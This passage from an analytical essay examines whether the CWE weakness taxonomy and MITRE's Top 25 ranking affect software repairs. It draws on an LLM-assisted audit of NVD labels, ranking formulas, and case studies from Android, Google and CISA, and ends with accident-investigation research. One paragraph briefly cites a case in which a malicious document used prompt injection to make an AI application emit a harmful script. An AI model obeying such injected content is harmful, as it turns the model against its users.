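The tool starts from profiles of the 842 CWE entries that analysts may use as labels. Each profile describes the underlying mistake, the conditions that trigger it, the security property it breaks, and similar weaknesses that people might confuse it with. The profile for an out-of-bounds write, for instance, distinguishes it from reading outside the buffer. Nong and colleagues had a language model write these profiles from MITRE's own entries. Training the tool on NVD labels would have taught it the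 labeling habits they wanted to check.

For each vulnerability, one agent collects the description, advisory, patch and relevant code, and writes a profile in a standard format. A second agent narrows the 842 entries to a short list and scores each one from 0 to 100. It is instructed to prefer the root cause over the consequence, and the most specific correct entry. If it can't choose between the leading candidates, it requests particular evidence from the first agent, such as whether the patch changes how much memory the program sets aside or only a later check.

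Nong and colleagues then use a separate model, the Arbitrator, to compare the tool's choice with the NVD's label. This step is necessary because the two can differ without either being wrong.

Nong and colleagues validated the two parts separately. To test the part that chooses labels, they assembled 100 vulnerabilities for which two of them agreed that the NVD's label clearly captured the root cause. The tool chose the same label for 85% of these and an acceptable one for 92%. Claude 4.6 Opus, a larger model, matched the NVD's label for 74% when it had to answer from a single prompt. Ordinary records are probably harder to label than these, because the researchers excluded every ambiguous or contested case.

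Nong and colleagues tested the Arbitrator on another 100 cases, which two of them had first judged independently with a kappa of 0.84. It was right in 90% and caught 42 of 50 known mislabels. The kappa again measures agreement on whether a label is acceptable, which is easier than choosing one. In a side experiment, three people with security knowledge chose labels themselves, using the same kinds of evidence as the tool. Their labels could have provided a small direct test of human agreement on CWE, but Nong and colleagues report only the time they took, a median of 4.2 minutes per vulnerability, compared with about one minute for the tool.

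### More often vague than wrong

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The NVD and the tool chose the same entry | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| They chose overlapping entries, both acceptable | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The NVD's label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The NVD's label is right and the tool is wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

If the Arbitrator's judgments are sound, the NVD's label is right or at least defensible in about 96% of cases, including the 15.30% in which the tool made the error, so the top row does not mean that half of all labels are wrong. Part of the gap also comes from the method. More than 16% of the labels are entries marked Discouraged or Prohibited, which the tool never chooses, so these labels had almost no chance of matching exactly.

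Nong and colleagues conclude that labeling has worsened over time. The evidence contradicted 1.0% of labels for 2017, 2.5% for 2018, and between 2.9% and 4.8% in every year since 2021. But the highest rate was 6.1%, for 2019. They also cite a fall in the share of records on which the tool and the NVD gave compatible labels. Most of that fall comes from the tool's own errors, which rose from 13% for 2017 to 19% for 2026, so the fall is weak evidence that the NVD's labeling has worsened.

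Labels on critical vulnerabilities were no more accurate than labels on those of medium severity. Accuracy varied more with the organization that published the record (the CNA). Nong and colleagues report a spread of roughly 70 percentage points between CNAs in how often the label matched exactly. Among the 15 CNAs in their published table, the range is narrower, from 39% for Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence, and some of the 15 have only about 20 records. Some of the spread may also come from the kinds of flaws each CNA handles. Wordfence specializes in WordPress, where cross-site scripting, the injection of malicious scripts into web pages, is common. The tool and the NVD agreed exactly on 89% of cross-site scripting flaws but only 47% of out-of-bounds writes.

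The audit is also limited as evidence on whether labels shape repairs, because its reference labels partly reflect the repairs that developers chose. Nong and colleagues treat the patch as the most authoritative evidence of a flaw's cause. If the company in the email example had fixed the tax return leak with a permission check, an auditor who read the patch would probably conclude that authorization had been missing. If the company had added a filter instead, the same auditor might well conclude that the product had failed to validate its input.

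### The 434 confirmed errors

Two of the researchers then checked all 564 suspected errors by hand, starting with the patch, then reading the advisory and the description if necessary. They confirmed 434 and rejected 130 (kappa 0.87), and the NVD acknowledged their report. The confirmed errors are 2.8% of the whole sample. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the Arbitrator missed 8 of the 50 known mislabels in its test.

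The most common error, at 23.1%, was labeling a consequence as the cause. One example involves AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method that needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message under the same key. The product picked its nonces at random, so the same one could come up twice. When that happens, an attacker can work out the key that authenticates messages and forge new ones. The NVD labeled the flaw "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which describes the result, an exposed key. The cause was nonce reuse, which has its own CWE entry. Someone who read only the NVD's label might try to restrict access to the key, but the product needed a way to guarantee that nonces never repeat.

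In an interview with Help Net Security, Summers also says that analysts, especially inexperienced ones, sometimes choose a label based on a vulnerability's impact. He adds that language models can make the same mistake, and that models trained on poor labels will reproduce them faster and at scale. If many CNAs adopt the same model, their labels could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

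In another 15.3% of the errors, the label was for the wrong kind of access failure. One website let people log in through an outside service and then attached them to any existing account with the same email address, so an attacker could take over someone else's account. The NVD labeled this missing authentication, although the outside service did authenticate the user. The flaw was in how the website linked that user to an account. The CNA had labeled it correctly, and both labels remained on the record.

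A flaw can also accumulate labels from different organizations, including incorrect ones. One AI application displayed text from its model without cleaning it first, so a malicious document could use prompt injection to make the model produce a harmful script. The CNA correctly labeled this as cross-site scripting. The NVD added "command injection", although no system command was involved, so counts of command injection flaws in AI products will now include this one.

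These errors don't follow a pattern that a simple rule could correct. The 434 cases include 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and in 80.5% the right label belongs to a different family of weaknesses than the wrong one.

### Asking the CNAs to check

MITRE checked labels differently for its 2025 Top 25 list, by asking the organizations that had published the records (CNAs) to review them. The list drew on 39,080 vulnerabilities from one year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). Software flagged 9,468 of them for review because the label was too broad or often misused, or because words in the description suggested a different weakness. MITRE sent these to the 281 CNAs responsible, with suggestions from a language model. By November 2025, 170 CNAs had confirmed or corrected the labels on 2,459 records.

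MITRE doesn't report how many of the 2,459 were corrections, so the review gives no error rate. The records were also not a random sample, and reviewers who have already seen a suggested answer aren't judging independently. The review did find a difference in habits that would distort any count. One CNA, with 1,884 of the flagged records, often listed both a correct specific weakness and its broader parent, so one flaw counted twice until MITRE deleted the parent.

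Labels appear to be becoming more specific. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that entries marked Discouraged received 5.42% of the labels in the Top 25, down from 10.19% the year before. Meanwhile, the share of records for which the CNA supplied a label rose from 53% to 67%. But MITRE also changed its method that year. It had previously converted every label to the NVD's list of 130 entries, which turned some specific labels into broad ones. MITRE says the old method would still have shown a decline, but doesn't say how large. The share of labels marked Allowed also fell, from 82% to 79%, while the share marked Allowed-with-Review doubled to 15%.

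Old records mostly keep their broad labels. Şimşek, Xia and colleagues found in *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases* that 16.2% of all NVD records had a Discouraged or Prohibited label in December 2024. Of the 10,026 records with a Prohibited label in August 2021, the NVD had given only 502 a valid one by December 2024. When the NVD changed one valid label to another, the new label was in the same branch of CWE more than 90% of the time, and usually narrower. Routine corrections therefore seem to make vague labels more precise, but may seldom catch errors like those Nong and colleagues found, where the flaw belongs in a different family.

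### Which errors would change a repair

An engineer who repairs a single flaw seldom needs its public label. One version of the text editor Vim could read past the end of a line it had copied. The public description mentioned only a "heap buffer overflow", and the NVD wrongly labeled the flaw an out-of-bounds write. The developers still fixed it correctly, by adding the missing marker at the end of the line, because they had the code and an error report that identified a read.

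Every vulnerability selected for the audit has a public fix, including all 434 with confirmed errors, so the audit could not have detected a flaw that stayed open because of its label. A wrong label could also mislead people who don't have the code, such as a customer who must protect a system before the patch is ready.

Budget holders are more likely to be misled by these errors because they may see only the counts. The table gives the share of each type of error, as measured by Nong and colleagues. The effects on spending are inferred from the examples.

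| Labeling error | Share of the 434 | Likely effect on someone who budgets by the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence in place of cause | 23.1% | May fund data protection when the problem is, say, faulty cryptography |
| Wrong type within the right family | 21.3% | Little, since reads and writes outside a buffer both argue for safer memory handling |
| Wrong interpreter for injected input | 19.5% | May fund safer database queries when the program is running input as code |
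| Wrong kind of access failure | 15.3% | May fund better logins when the problem is permissions, or the reverse |
| Discouraged entry in the wrong branch | 10.3% | Gets a count too vague to act on, or one that points elsewhere |
| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | Sees one category as larger than it is |

Outright errors occur in 2.8% of records, so they are unlikely to change which broad family of weaknesses looks largest. Vague labels are a bigger problem for narrower decisions. Among 232 vulnerabilities the NVD had labeled as missing authorization, the tool chose the same entry for only 47%. In another 35%, the Arbitrator decided that the NVD was right and the tool was wrong, even though the tool had access to the patch. A manager deciding whether forty cases of missing authorization justify a new permission system could get a noticeably different count from another analyst.

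## Trend data and company histories: did CWE change what gets repaired?

If CWE changes what organizations repair, the weaknesses it publicizes most should become rarer. The NVD's labels are accurate enough to count broad families of weakness, but the ranking of the 25 worst weaknesses that MITRE has published every year since 2019 depends heavily on how MITRE counts and on how hard people look for flaws. The histories of companies that have nearly eliminated a type of flaw are more informative.

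### Fifteen stubborn weaknesses

MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) lists 15 weaknesses that appeared in every Top 25 from 2019 to 2023. They include cross-site scripting, SQL injection, out-of-bounds writes, passwords written into a program's code, and path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open a file outside the permitted folder. MITRE groups the 15 by origin: careless handling of untrusted input, programming languages that give little help with managing memory, and poor security design. It concludes that developers need more focused training.

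Eleven of the 15 are still on MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), so those 11 have been on all seven lists. The four that dropped off are the broad Class of memory-buffer errors (CWE-119), integer overflow, improper authentication and hard-coded credentials. Their departure is weak evidence that code has improved, because MITRE suspects that a new counting rule explains most of the drops on the 2025 list, though not that of integer overflow.

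Steve Christey of MITRE used a harsher word, "unforgivable," in his 2007 paper *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*. According to Zorz's (2026) summary of the standard in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, a vulnerability is unforgivable if it comes from a well-documented mistake and has an obvious attack path and a trivial exploit. The word describes how little excuse the developer had, whereas "stubborn" describes a weakness's rank over several years. Use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, is one of the stubborn weaknesses, but many instances would be forgivable because such bugs can be very hard to spot in a large program.

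The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used both terms, "stubborn" and "unforgivable," in an August 2026 review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Press accounts disagree on which group makes up 41.5% of CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used, but it is almost certainly the stubborn weaknesses. Zorz applies the figure to stubborn weaknesses and separately reports that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have counted as unforgivable in 2007. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) reports the same two findings. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) applies the 41.5% to "unforgivable" weaknesses instead. Its wording closely matches a quotation in the same article from a security company's executive, who may have merged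 the two findings.

MITRE's own figures are consistent with that reading. In its 2025 list, the 11 remaining stubborn weaknesses account for 83 exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) counts 182 exploited vulnerabilities for about the same year, so the 11 weaknesses account for roughly 46% of them, or a little less if some vulnerabilities have two labels. These figures can't rule out the other reading, because several weaknesses would qualify under both terms.

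The KEV catalog also does not cover every vulnerability that attackers exploit. Gale notes that CISA added 245 vulnerabilities to it in 2025, while VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884.

According to Zorz, CISA says these weaknesses persist because of organizational culture and slow adoption of secure design. She points out that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges by software companies have achieved so little. If CISA is right about culture, naming a weakness and publishing its remedies is not enough to make companies remove it. But a weakness can also stay on the list while developers make real progress against it.

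### What the ranking formula can detect

MITRE scores each weakness by multiplying how common it is by how severe it is:

Frequency = (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

Severity = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Score = Frequency × Severity × 100

Here n is the number of vulnerability records with that weakness label, and s is their average CVSS severity score. The minimum and maximum come from the whole dataset, in which MITRE ranked 571 weaknesses, according to its *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025).

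Suppose the most common weakness has 5,001 records, the rarest has one, and average severity runs from 3 to 10. A weakness with 1,001 records and an average severity of 8 has a frequency of 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.20 and a severity of 5 / 7 ≈ 0.71. Multiplying the two and scaling by 100 gives a score of about 14.3.

If developers everywhere made half as many mistakes of every kind, the top and bottom of the frequency fraction would both halve, so the frequency would still be 0.20 and the score would still be 14.3. All 25 weaknesses would keep their places, even though software had become much safer. A weakness drops down the list only if it declines faster than its neighbors. The 11 weaknesses that have been on every list may therefore have become rarer, but they have not clearly declined faster than the rest.

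Raw counts avoid this problem but have others. The table shows the total number of labels the Top 25 weaknesses received in each edition, based on figures from MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) and its 2025 counterpart.

| Edition | Labels on the Top 25 weaknesses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27,347 | |
| 2024 | 19,797 | −28% |
| 2025 | 28,336 | +43% |

MITRE says the 2024 fall of a quarter may have happened because the NVD left many records from the first half of that year without a label. The 2023 edition also drew on two years of records, and the later ones on a single year. Programmers did not improve that much in one year and then get worse again. Records of out-of-bounds writes alone fell by more than 2,000, and someone who had spent the previous year campaigning for safer memory handling could easily have taken credit for the drop.

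Counts also rise when people search harder. The NVD recorded 45,207 flaws between January and July 27, 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier. VulnCheck reports that disclosures rose 563% in a year for Google's Chrome browser and 157% for Mozilla, and attributes such increases to AI tools that help find flaws. Most of these flaws were probably already in the code, so the increases presumably don't mean that programmers became much more careless.

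This makes it hard to interpret any rise in a publicized weakness. If scanner vendors start looking for a weakness because it is in the Top 25, they will find more of it, and its count will rise for a year or two before it falls, even if the list is working.

### How a counting rule moves attention

Over the five years to 2023, CWE-119, the broad Class of memory-buffer errors, fell from 1st to 17th. MITRE called this a small but encouraging development and suggested that growing interest in memory safety might explain it. But the CWE program discourages using that label when a narrower one fits, such as out-of-bounds write, which ranked 1st in 2023. A switch to narrower labels would have produced the same fall even if nobody had repaired anything.

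MITRE accepts this kind of explanation for other weaknesses. *Trends in Real-World CWEs* (2023) says that "untrusted search path", a flaw in how a program looks for the files it needs, fell from 22nd place to outside the top 40. MITRE thinks this probably happened because analysts learned to distinguish it from "uncontrolled search path element", which climbed to 27th.

The largest change of this kind came in 2025, when MITRE began counting labels as analysts had written them. Until then, it had converted them to View-1003, the NVD's list of 130 entries. It counted a narrower label under the closest broader entry on that list and left out any label that had no broader entry there.

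Improper privilege management (CWE-269) covers mistakes in granting or removing special rights for users or programs. It had 219 records under the new rule but would have had 633 under the old one, because MITRE would have added the records from its narrower entries, such as running a program with unnecessary privileges (88 records). If average severity stayed the same, the old rule would have given CWE-269 nearly three times the score. MITRE says the higher count would likely have kept it in the Top 25. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025) shows that it instead fell from 15th place to 29th. One of its narrower entries, incorrect privilege assignment, just missed the list at 26th.

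CWE-269's change in rank came from splitting one count into several. The Top 25 still contains several related entries on access control, but a security manager who reads only that list might wrongly conclude that excessive privileges had become less of a problem. CWE-269 had four exploited vulnerabilities that year, while seven of the weaknesses in the Top 25 had none.

The new rule moved other weaknesses up the ranking. Stack and heap overflows, which overwrite different parts of memory, had previously counted as out-of-bounds writes. In 2025 they ranked separately, at 14th and 16th, and out-of-bounds write fell from 2nd to 5th, probably in part because their records no longer counted toward it.

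Specific counts and totals suit different decisions, so neither rule is wrong. But switching programming languages would deal with all three weaknesses, and the new rule makes that switch look less urgent even though the flaws are the same.

The ranking also depends on whether MITRE counts reported flaws or exploited ones. MITRE applied the same formula to the 182 exploited vulnerabilities and got quite a different order.

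| Weakness | Rank among reported flaws, 2025 | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Outside the top 10 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | Outside the top 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 |
| OS command injection (an attacker's input runs as an operating-system command) | 9 | 1 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 4 |

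A company would spend first on its web pages if it followed the left-hand column, and on keeping attackers from running commands if it followed the right. The right-hand column is not simply the better guide, though, because MITRE notes that defenders may have trouble detecting attacks on authorization. In the email example, the assistant sent the tax return using the customer's own rights, so the transfer would have looked like ordinary use.

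### Memory safety in Android

Memory-safety bugs, such as out-of-bounds writes and use after free, occur mostly in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves. Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these bugs automatically. Google added support for Rust to Android's operating system code in 2021 and has written a growing share of new code in the safer languages.

Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024) reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google announced in November 2025 that the share had dropped below 20%. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Vander Stoep's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), so the share did not fall in those years just because other kinds of bug increased.

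Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert explain that developers gradually find and fix the bugs in code, so older code tends to have fewer left, and most memory-safety bugs are in new or recently changed code. If the new code is in a safe language, developers add few new memory-safety bugs, and the old ones continue to decline. This partly answers Zorz's objection that eliminating memory-safety flaws often means an expensive rewrite over several years.

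Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from the change of language, because there was no comparison version of Android that stayed with C++, and Google was also improving its testing tools and its protections for older code during those years. But the language is a very plausible main cause. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and run-time checks normally stop a program that tries to read or write outside a buffer.

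CWE does not appear to have prompted the change. Google's argument relies on its own vulnerability records, divided into memory-safety bugs and everything else. That division is a two-category taxonomy, and it seems to have influenced the repair by the counting route. Google's engineers could show that one type of mistake caused most of their vulnerabilities and that one decision would prevent most of those mistakes. They didn't need hundreds of entries or very accurate labels to show this. An analyst who confuses an out-of-bounds read with an out-of-bounds write still counts the bug as a memory-safety bug.

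### Cross-site scripting at Google

Cross-site scripting is possible when a program inserts a user's text into a web page without first making it harmless. An attacker could, for example, enter a script as their name. The traditional remedy is to tell programmers to convert special characters every time they insert text. Programmers insert text thousands of times in a large application, and forgetting the conversion once is enough to allow an attack.

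Kern (2014), in *Securing the Tangled Web*, describes how Google took that responsibility away from individual programmers. The functions that write to a page now accept only a special type of value that marks its contents as safe, instead of ordinary text. Only a small set of functions, which security engineers have reviewed, can create these values. A programmer who tries to insert a user's name directly gets an error before the program runs. Page templates convert the text automatically, in the way that each part of the page requires. Security engineers then have to check the few functions that create safe values, instead of every page. Kern reports a substantial drop in cross-site scripting bugs in the applications that adopted this design.

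Other organizations had the same label for the problem as Google. Cross-site scripting has been on all seven Top 25 lists since 2019 and ranked first in both 2024 and 2025. It gained more than 3,000 records between those two editions. Some of that increase is due to better searching, but the contrast with Google suggests that the lack of a label wasn't what held back repairs. Google controlled its programmers' tools, so it could make the unsafe method unavailable, but a small company that builds its website from other people's plug-ins usually can't.

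Google's design is also unlikely to have come from CWE, because Microsoft engineers coined the name "cross-site scripting" in 2000, six years before CWE's first draft. An outside researcher could use CWE-79, the entry for cross-site scripting, to measure how well the design works, but Google could count its own bugs without CWE.

### SQL injection and a remedy that came first

A program that looks up a customer might build its database command by joining fixed text to whatever the user typed. In SQL injection, the user types something that changes the command, for example so that it returns every customer. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command to the database with a blank in it and sending the user's text separately. The database has already worked out what the command means, so it treats the text only as a value. (Whether anyone can separate instructions from data this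 cleanly for a language model is another matter.)

Java's standard database interface has offered parameterized queries since 1997. The first well-known public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. The remedy was therefore available before the problem had a common name, and well before it had a CWE number, so CWE can't have prompted its invention. But CWE's entry for SQL injection recommends parameterized queries and may have persuaded some programmers to use them.

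SQL injection was nevertheless 3rd on the 2023 and 2024 lists and 2nd in 2025, when it gained almost 1,000 records. An official label and an easy, well-documented fix have therefore not eliminated the flaw. We can't tell from these figures how many products have stopped being vulnerable, because a product without the flaw generates no record.

One likely reason is that the unsafe method still works. A programmer can join text to a command in one line, and the program passes its tests without an error. Google's design for web pages differs mainly by producing an error when a programmer uses the unsafe method. If that is the important difference, a taxonomy is most likely to affect repairs when someone with authority over the programming tools uses it to decide what to forbid. Adding the same remedy to an entry that individual programmers may never read would do much less.

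### The 2024 Secure by Design alerts

In 2024, CISA and the FBI tried to reach people with that authority through a series of Secure by Design alerts, each urging software executives to eliminate one class of vulnerability from their products. In the alert on SQL injection, the agencies told executives to have their code reviewed and to make parameterized queries standard. They also noted that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

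Attacks appear to have prompted the alerts. The SQL injection alert followed a criminal group's mass exploitation of MOVEit, a file-transfer product, in 2023. The alert on OS command injection followed attacks on network equipment from several manufacturers. Because these weaknesses already had names, CISA could address a whole industry instead of the vendors whose products had just been attacked. CWE, or the older vocabulary it inherited, may therefore have widened the response without starting it.

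| Weakness | Month of alert | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | March 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Path traversal | May 2024 | 5 | 6 |
| OS command injection | July 2024 | 7 | 9 |
| Cross-site scripting | September 2024 | 1 | 1 |

These movements are too small and too mixed to count as evidence either way. The 2025 list covers vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and June 2025, and the alert on cross-site scripting came out after that period had begun. A vendor that responded with a redesign would need more than a year to ship it, and a thorough review of old code would at first increase the number of recorded vulnerabilities. MITRE also changed its counting rule between the two editions.

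The 2026 review continues the same approach. According to Zorz, CISA pairs recurring weaknesses, such as injection and poor file handling, with the practices that prevent them. CISA also warns that many exploited vulnerabilities involve more than one category, and advises developers to prioritize weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit together. Developers can't easily follow that advice using a ranking that scores each weakness separately.

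### Buyers, scanners and the order of patching

CISA also wants customers to put pressure on vendors. CISA's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) advises purchasing managers to use the list as a benchmark when comparing vendors, and security teams to use it in testing. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) again links the list to Secure by Demand, the agency's guidance for buyers. Zorz explains that, under this guidance, customers should ask which classes of vulnerability a vendor has already eliminated. This is more useful than asking how many vulnerabilities the vendor has published, since the number may be low only because nobody looked for them.

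These documents show how CISA wants people to use the list, but not how people actually use it. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, goes beyond advice. Version 3.2.1, from 2018, required developers to address common coding flaws, including injection and cross-site scripting, and cited OWASP's guide and the CWE Top 25 as examples of current best practice. Such a requirement could well change a company's budget. To show that it did, someone would have to compare spending or repairs at businesses that came under the rule with those at similar businesses that did not, or find scanner vendors that added checks for certain flaws because the standard named them.

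Weakness types have little role in deciding which patches US federal agencies install first. According to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 tells agencies to consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers could automate the exploit, and how much technical impact it would have. The type of weakness may affect the last two, but an agency does not need a CWE label to assess any of the four. CISA (2026) also announced in September the end of its weekly vulnerability bulletin, as part of a move from severity scores to evidence of exploitation and exposure.

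This makes sense for an agency that can only install what the vendor provides. When a patch exists, an administrator installs it the same way whether it fixes SQL injection or a buffer overflow. If CWE affects repairs, it is more likely to do so at the vendor, in how engineers write the patch or design the next product.

The most prominent figures on repair are about customers. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that, according to the telecommunications company Verizon, only about a quarter of the known exploited vulnerabilities it detected had been fully fixed, and repair times had increased. Lagonsin, citing CISA's review, reports that critical infrastructure operators are patching such vulnerabilities faster than before, but still later than CISA recommends. Both findings can be true because they cover different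 groups of organizations, but neither compares repair across types of weakness.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. A third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years before being fixed. But that period includes the time before anyone knew about the flaw, so it depends on how long discovery took as well as on the effort put into the repair. Even the time from report to patch would be hard to interpret by weakness type. If vendors fixed cross-site scripting in a week and privilege errors in two months, the most likely reason would be that cross-site scripting often takes a one-line change, while privilege errors may require a redesign.

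### What would identify an effect

The obvious test is to compare a weakness before and after it joined the Top 25. Missing authorization, the security engineer's label for the tax return leak, ranked 36th in 2019 and joined the list at 25th in 2020. It rose to 11th in 2023, 9th in 2024 and 4th in 2025. MITRE said in 2023 that developers might not be adding permission checks consistently, even though the weakness had been on the list for years.

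The weakness's rise after it joined the list may not mean that the list failed. Being listed may have led more researchers to look for missing permission checks and more analysts to use the label. The weakness was also added because it was already rising, so the later rise may be the same trend. A fall after listing can be misleading too. A weakness added after one unusually bad year will probably fall the next year whatever developers do, and readers could wrongly credit the list.

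Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing weaknesses just above and just below the cutoff. In 2025, uncontrolled allocation of resources came 25th and incorrect privilege assignment came 26th. Small differences in labeling could have reversed them, so the two were probably already growing at similar rates. If weaknesses in 25th place regularly received more attention over the next few years than those in 26th, the list would be the likely cause. But seven editions supply only a handful of such pairs, and MITRE also gives the runners-up some publicity by publishing them in its "On the Cusp" list.

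The 2025 rule change is a better test because it moved weaknesses for reasons unrelated to how often programmers made the mistake. Improper privilege management dropped off the list, and stack and heap overflows were added under their own names. If the Top 25 affects where organizations put their effort, work on privilege errors should have slowed after December 2025, compared with its earlier trend and with similar weaknesses that kept their rank. The overflows are a weaker test because the list already covered them as out-of-bounds writes.

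The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of comparison. CVE counts won't do, for the reasons that make the ranking unreliable. Better measures would be:

- the dates on which scanner vendors added or improved checks for each weakness
- the time from a private report to a patch, compared with the same vendor's earlier times for that weakness
- the share of new code that uses a method which rules the weakness out
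- budget requests and contracts that cite the list by name

gHale (2026), in *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities*, reports that CISA intended its review as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery became widespread. A study that compares 2025 with 2027 would have to separate any effect of the list from the effect of AI tools finding many more flaws. Comparing weaknesses within the same year helps, but only if the tools are about equally good at finding all of them. They may well be better at finding a buffer overflow, which crashes the program, than a missing permission check, which produces no error.

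MITRE's published analyses of the lists from 2019 to 2025 track ranks and record counts and suggest reasons for the changes, but they don't compare repairs of listed and unlisted weaknesses. For companies like Google, internal documents would be more useful than MITRE's analyses or such a comparison. A planning memo that cited a CWE ranking before engineers chose Rust, or before they changed how programs write to web pages, would be direct evidence that the list had influenced the decision. If the memo cited only the company's own bug counts, CWE would at most have helped outsiders measure the result.

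## Studies of accident investigators: does the method decide the remedy?

Software records rarely show why a company chose one repair over another. Accident reports are more useful because investigators usually record both what caused the accident and what should change. Researchers have compared these causes and remedies in transport, nuclear power, construction and hospitals.

### Eight manuals, one kind of accident model

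An investigation method starts from an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined the models behind eight investigation manuals. It compared the manuals' assumptions about how causes combine, the kinds of factors investigators should consider, and the steps they should follow.

All eight manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models. In these models, an accident comes at the end of a chain of events, but only when several conditions, some of them long-standing, combine. The researchers conclude that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model. Those causes then typically become the problems people try to fix. If so, changing the categories in a manual should change what people fix.

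However, the eight manuals all used the same kind of model, so they can't show whether a different kind would have led to different causes. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) also report, in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then what?"), that the manuals gave strong support for analysis and report writing, but weaker and more varied support for designing remedies, introducing them and following up.

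### Where investigators stop looking

The same three researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) to learn what leads investigators away from the ideal of finding the causes first and then fixing them. Six worked in health care, four in road traffic, three each in rail, shipping and nuclear power, and three at the work environment authority.

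Many investigators stopped their analysis at "preventable causes", the level at which they could find a remedy that was practical at the time. In those cases the available remedies helped determine the official cause, which goes further than the rival possibility that cost decides the fix. Anyone who later compared the causes with the remedies would see a close match and might wrongly conclude that the analysis had led to the remedies.

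Other rules for stopping were just as loosely connected to the accident. Hutchinson, in a summary also titled *What you find is not always what you fix*, reports that some investigators stopped once they had described factors three steps back from the event, and others once they had about five fixes. Sometimes a report supported a fix the organization was already considering. Some investigators said cost played no part, while others admitted that it did and that they might propose a cheaper remedy until a better one became possible. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made the managers' own role harder to examine.

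The investigators nevertheless believed that they followed the ideal, and none of them named poor methods as a constraint. The researchers concluded that better methods probably would not remove most of these pressures. But the investigators may have overlooked the influence of their methods, because someone who has used only one method may not notice what it leaves out. Strömgren, Bergqvist and Andersson, who evaluated nine investigation methods, had the impression that people choose a method without much reflection or argument.

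Interviews show that the pressure continues after the analysis is finished, though they can't show how often each pressure changes a recommendation. The organization that receives a recommendation can often decide whether to carry it out, and Lundberg and colleagues found four main kinds of resistance: the cost, unwillingness to follow rules, demands for better justification, and a view that safety isn't very important. They warn that a balanced investigation can become lopsided if certain types of remedy are always blocked.

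### One death, three investigations

In October 2010 a patient at a Swedish university hospital was recovering from heart valve surgery with a temporary pacemaker. The surgical intensive care unit was running short of beds, so doctors moved the patient to the cardiology intensive care unit for the night. Staff there connected a heart monitor but did not enter that the patient had a pacemaker, so the monitor could not raise an adequate alarm. A nurse later found the patient lifeless.

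In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared three bodies' reports on the same death. They expected that bodies with different purposes might find different causes.

| Body | Time taken | Report | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months | 14 pages | Find the causes and a routine to prevent a recurrence |
| National Board of Health and Welfare | 24 months | 18 pages | Judge whether the hospital had met its legal duties |
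| Swedish Accident Investigation Authority | 33 months | 81 pages | Find the causes and address recommendations to regulators |

The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, and their lists were nearly the same. Both included a failed handover between staff, the lack of a formal routine for patients placed in another unit, and problems with how staff used the monitor. Every cause fell within the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. Neither body named a cause outside the hospital, such as a national shortage of intensive care beds. According to Wrigstad and colleagues, all three bodies assumed a linear chain of events that began with a human error.

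This fits the idea that the accident model matters more than the time or money available. But the three investigations were not independent. The National Board mainly reviewed the hospital's work, and the hospital's report may well have influenced the accident authority too.

The hospital and the accident authority listed almost the same causes but recommended different remedies. The hospital aimed its measures at working procedures and staff behavior. The accident authority, which by law can address only regulators, wanted the regulator to ensure that the hospital adopted and followed a safety management system. The most obvious reason for the difference is that the two bodies were allowed to address different people.

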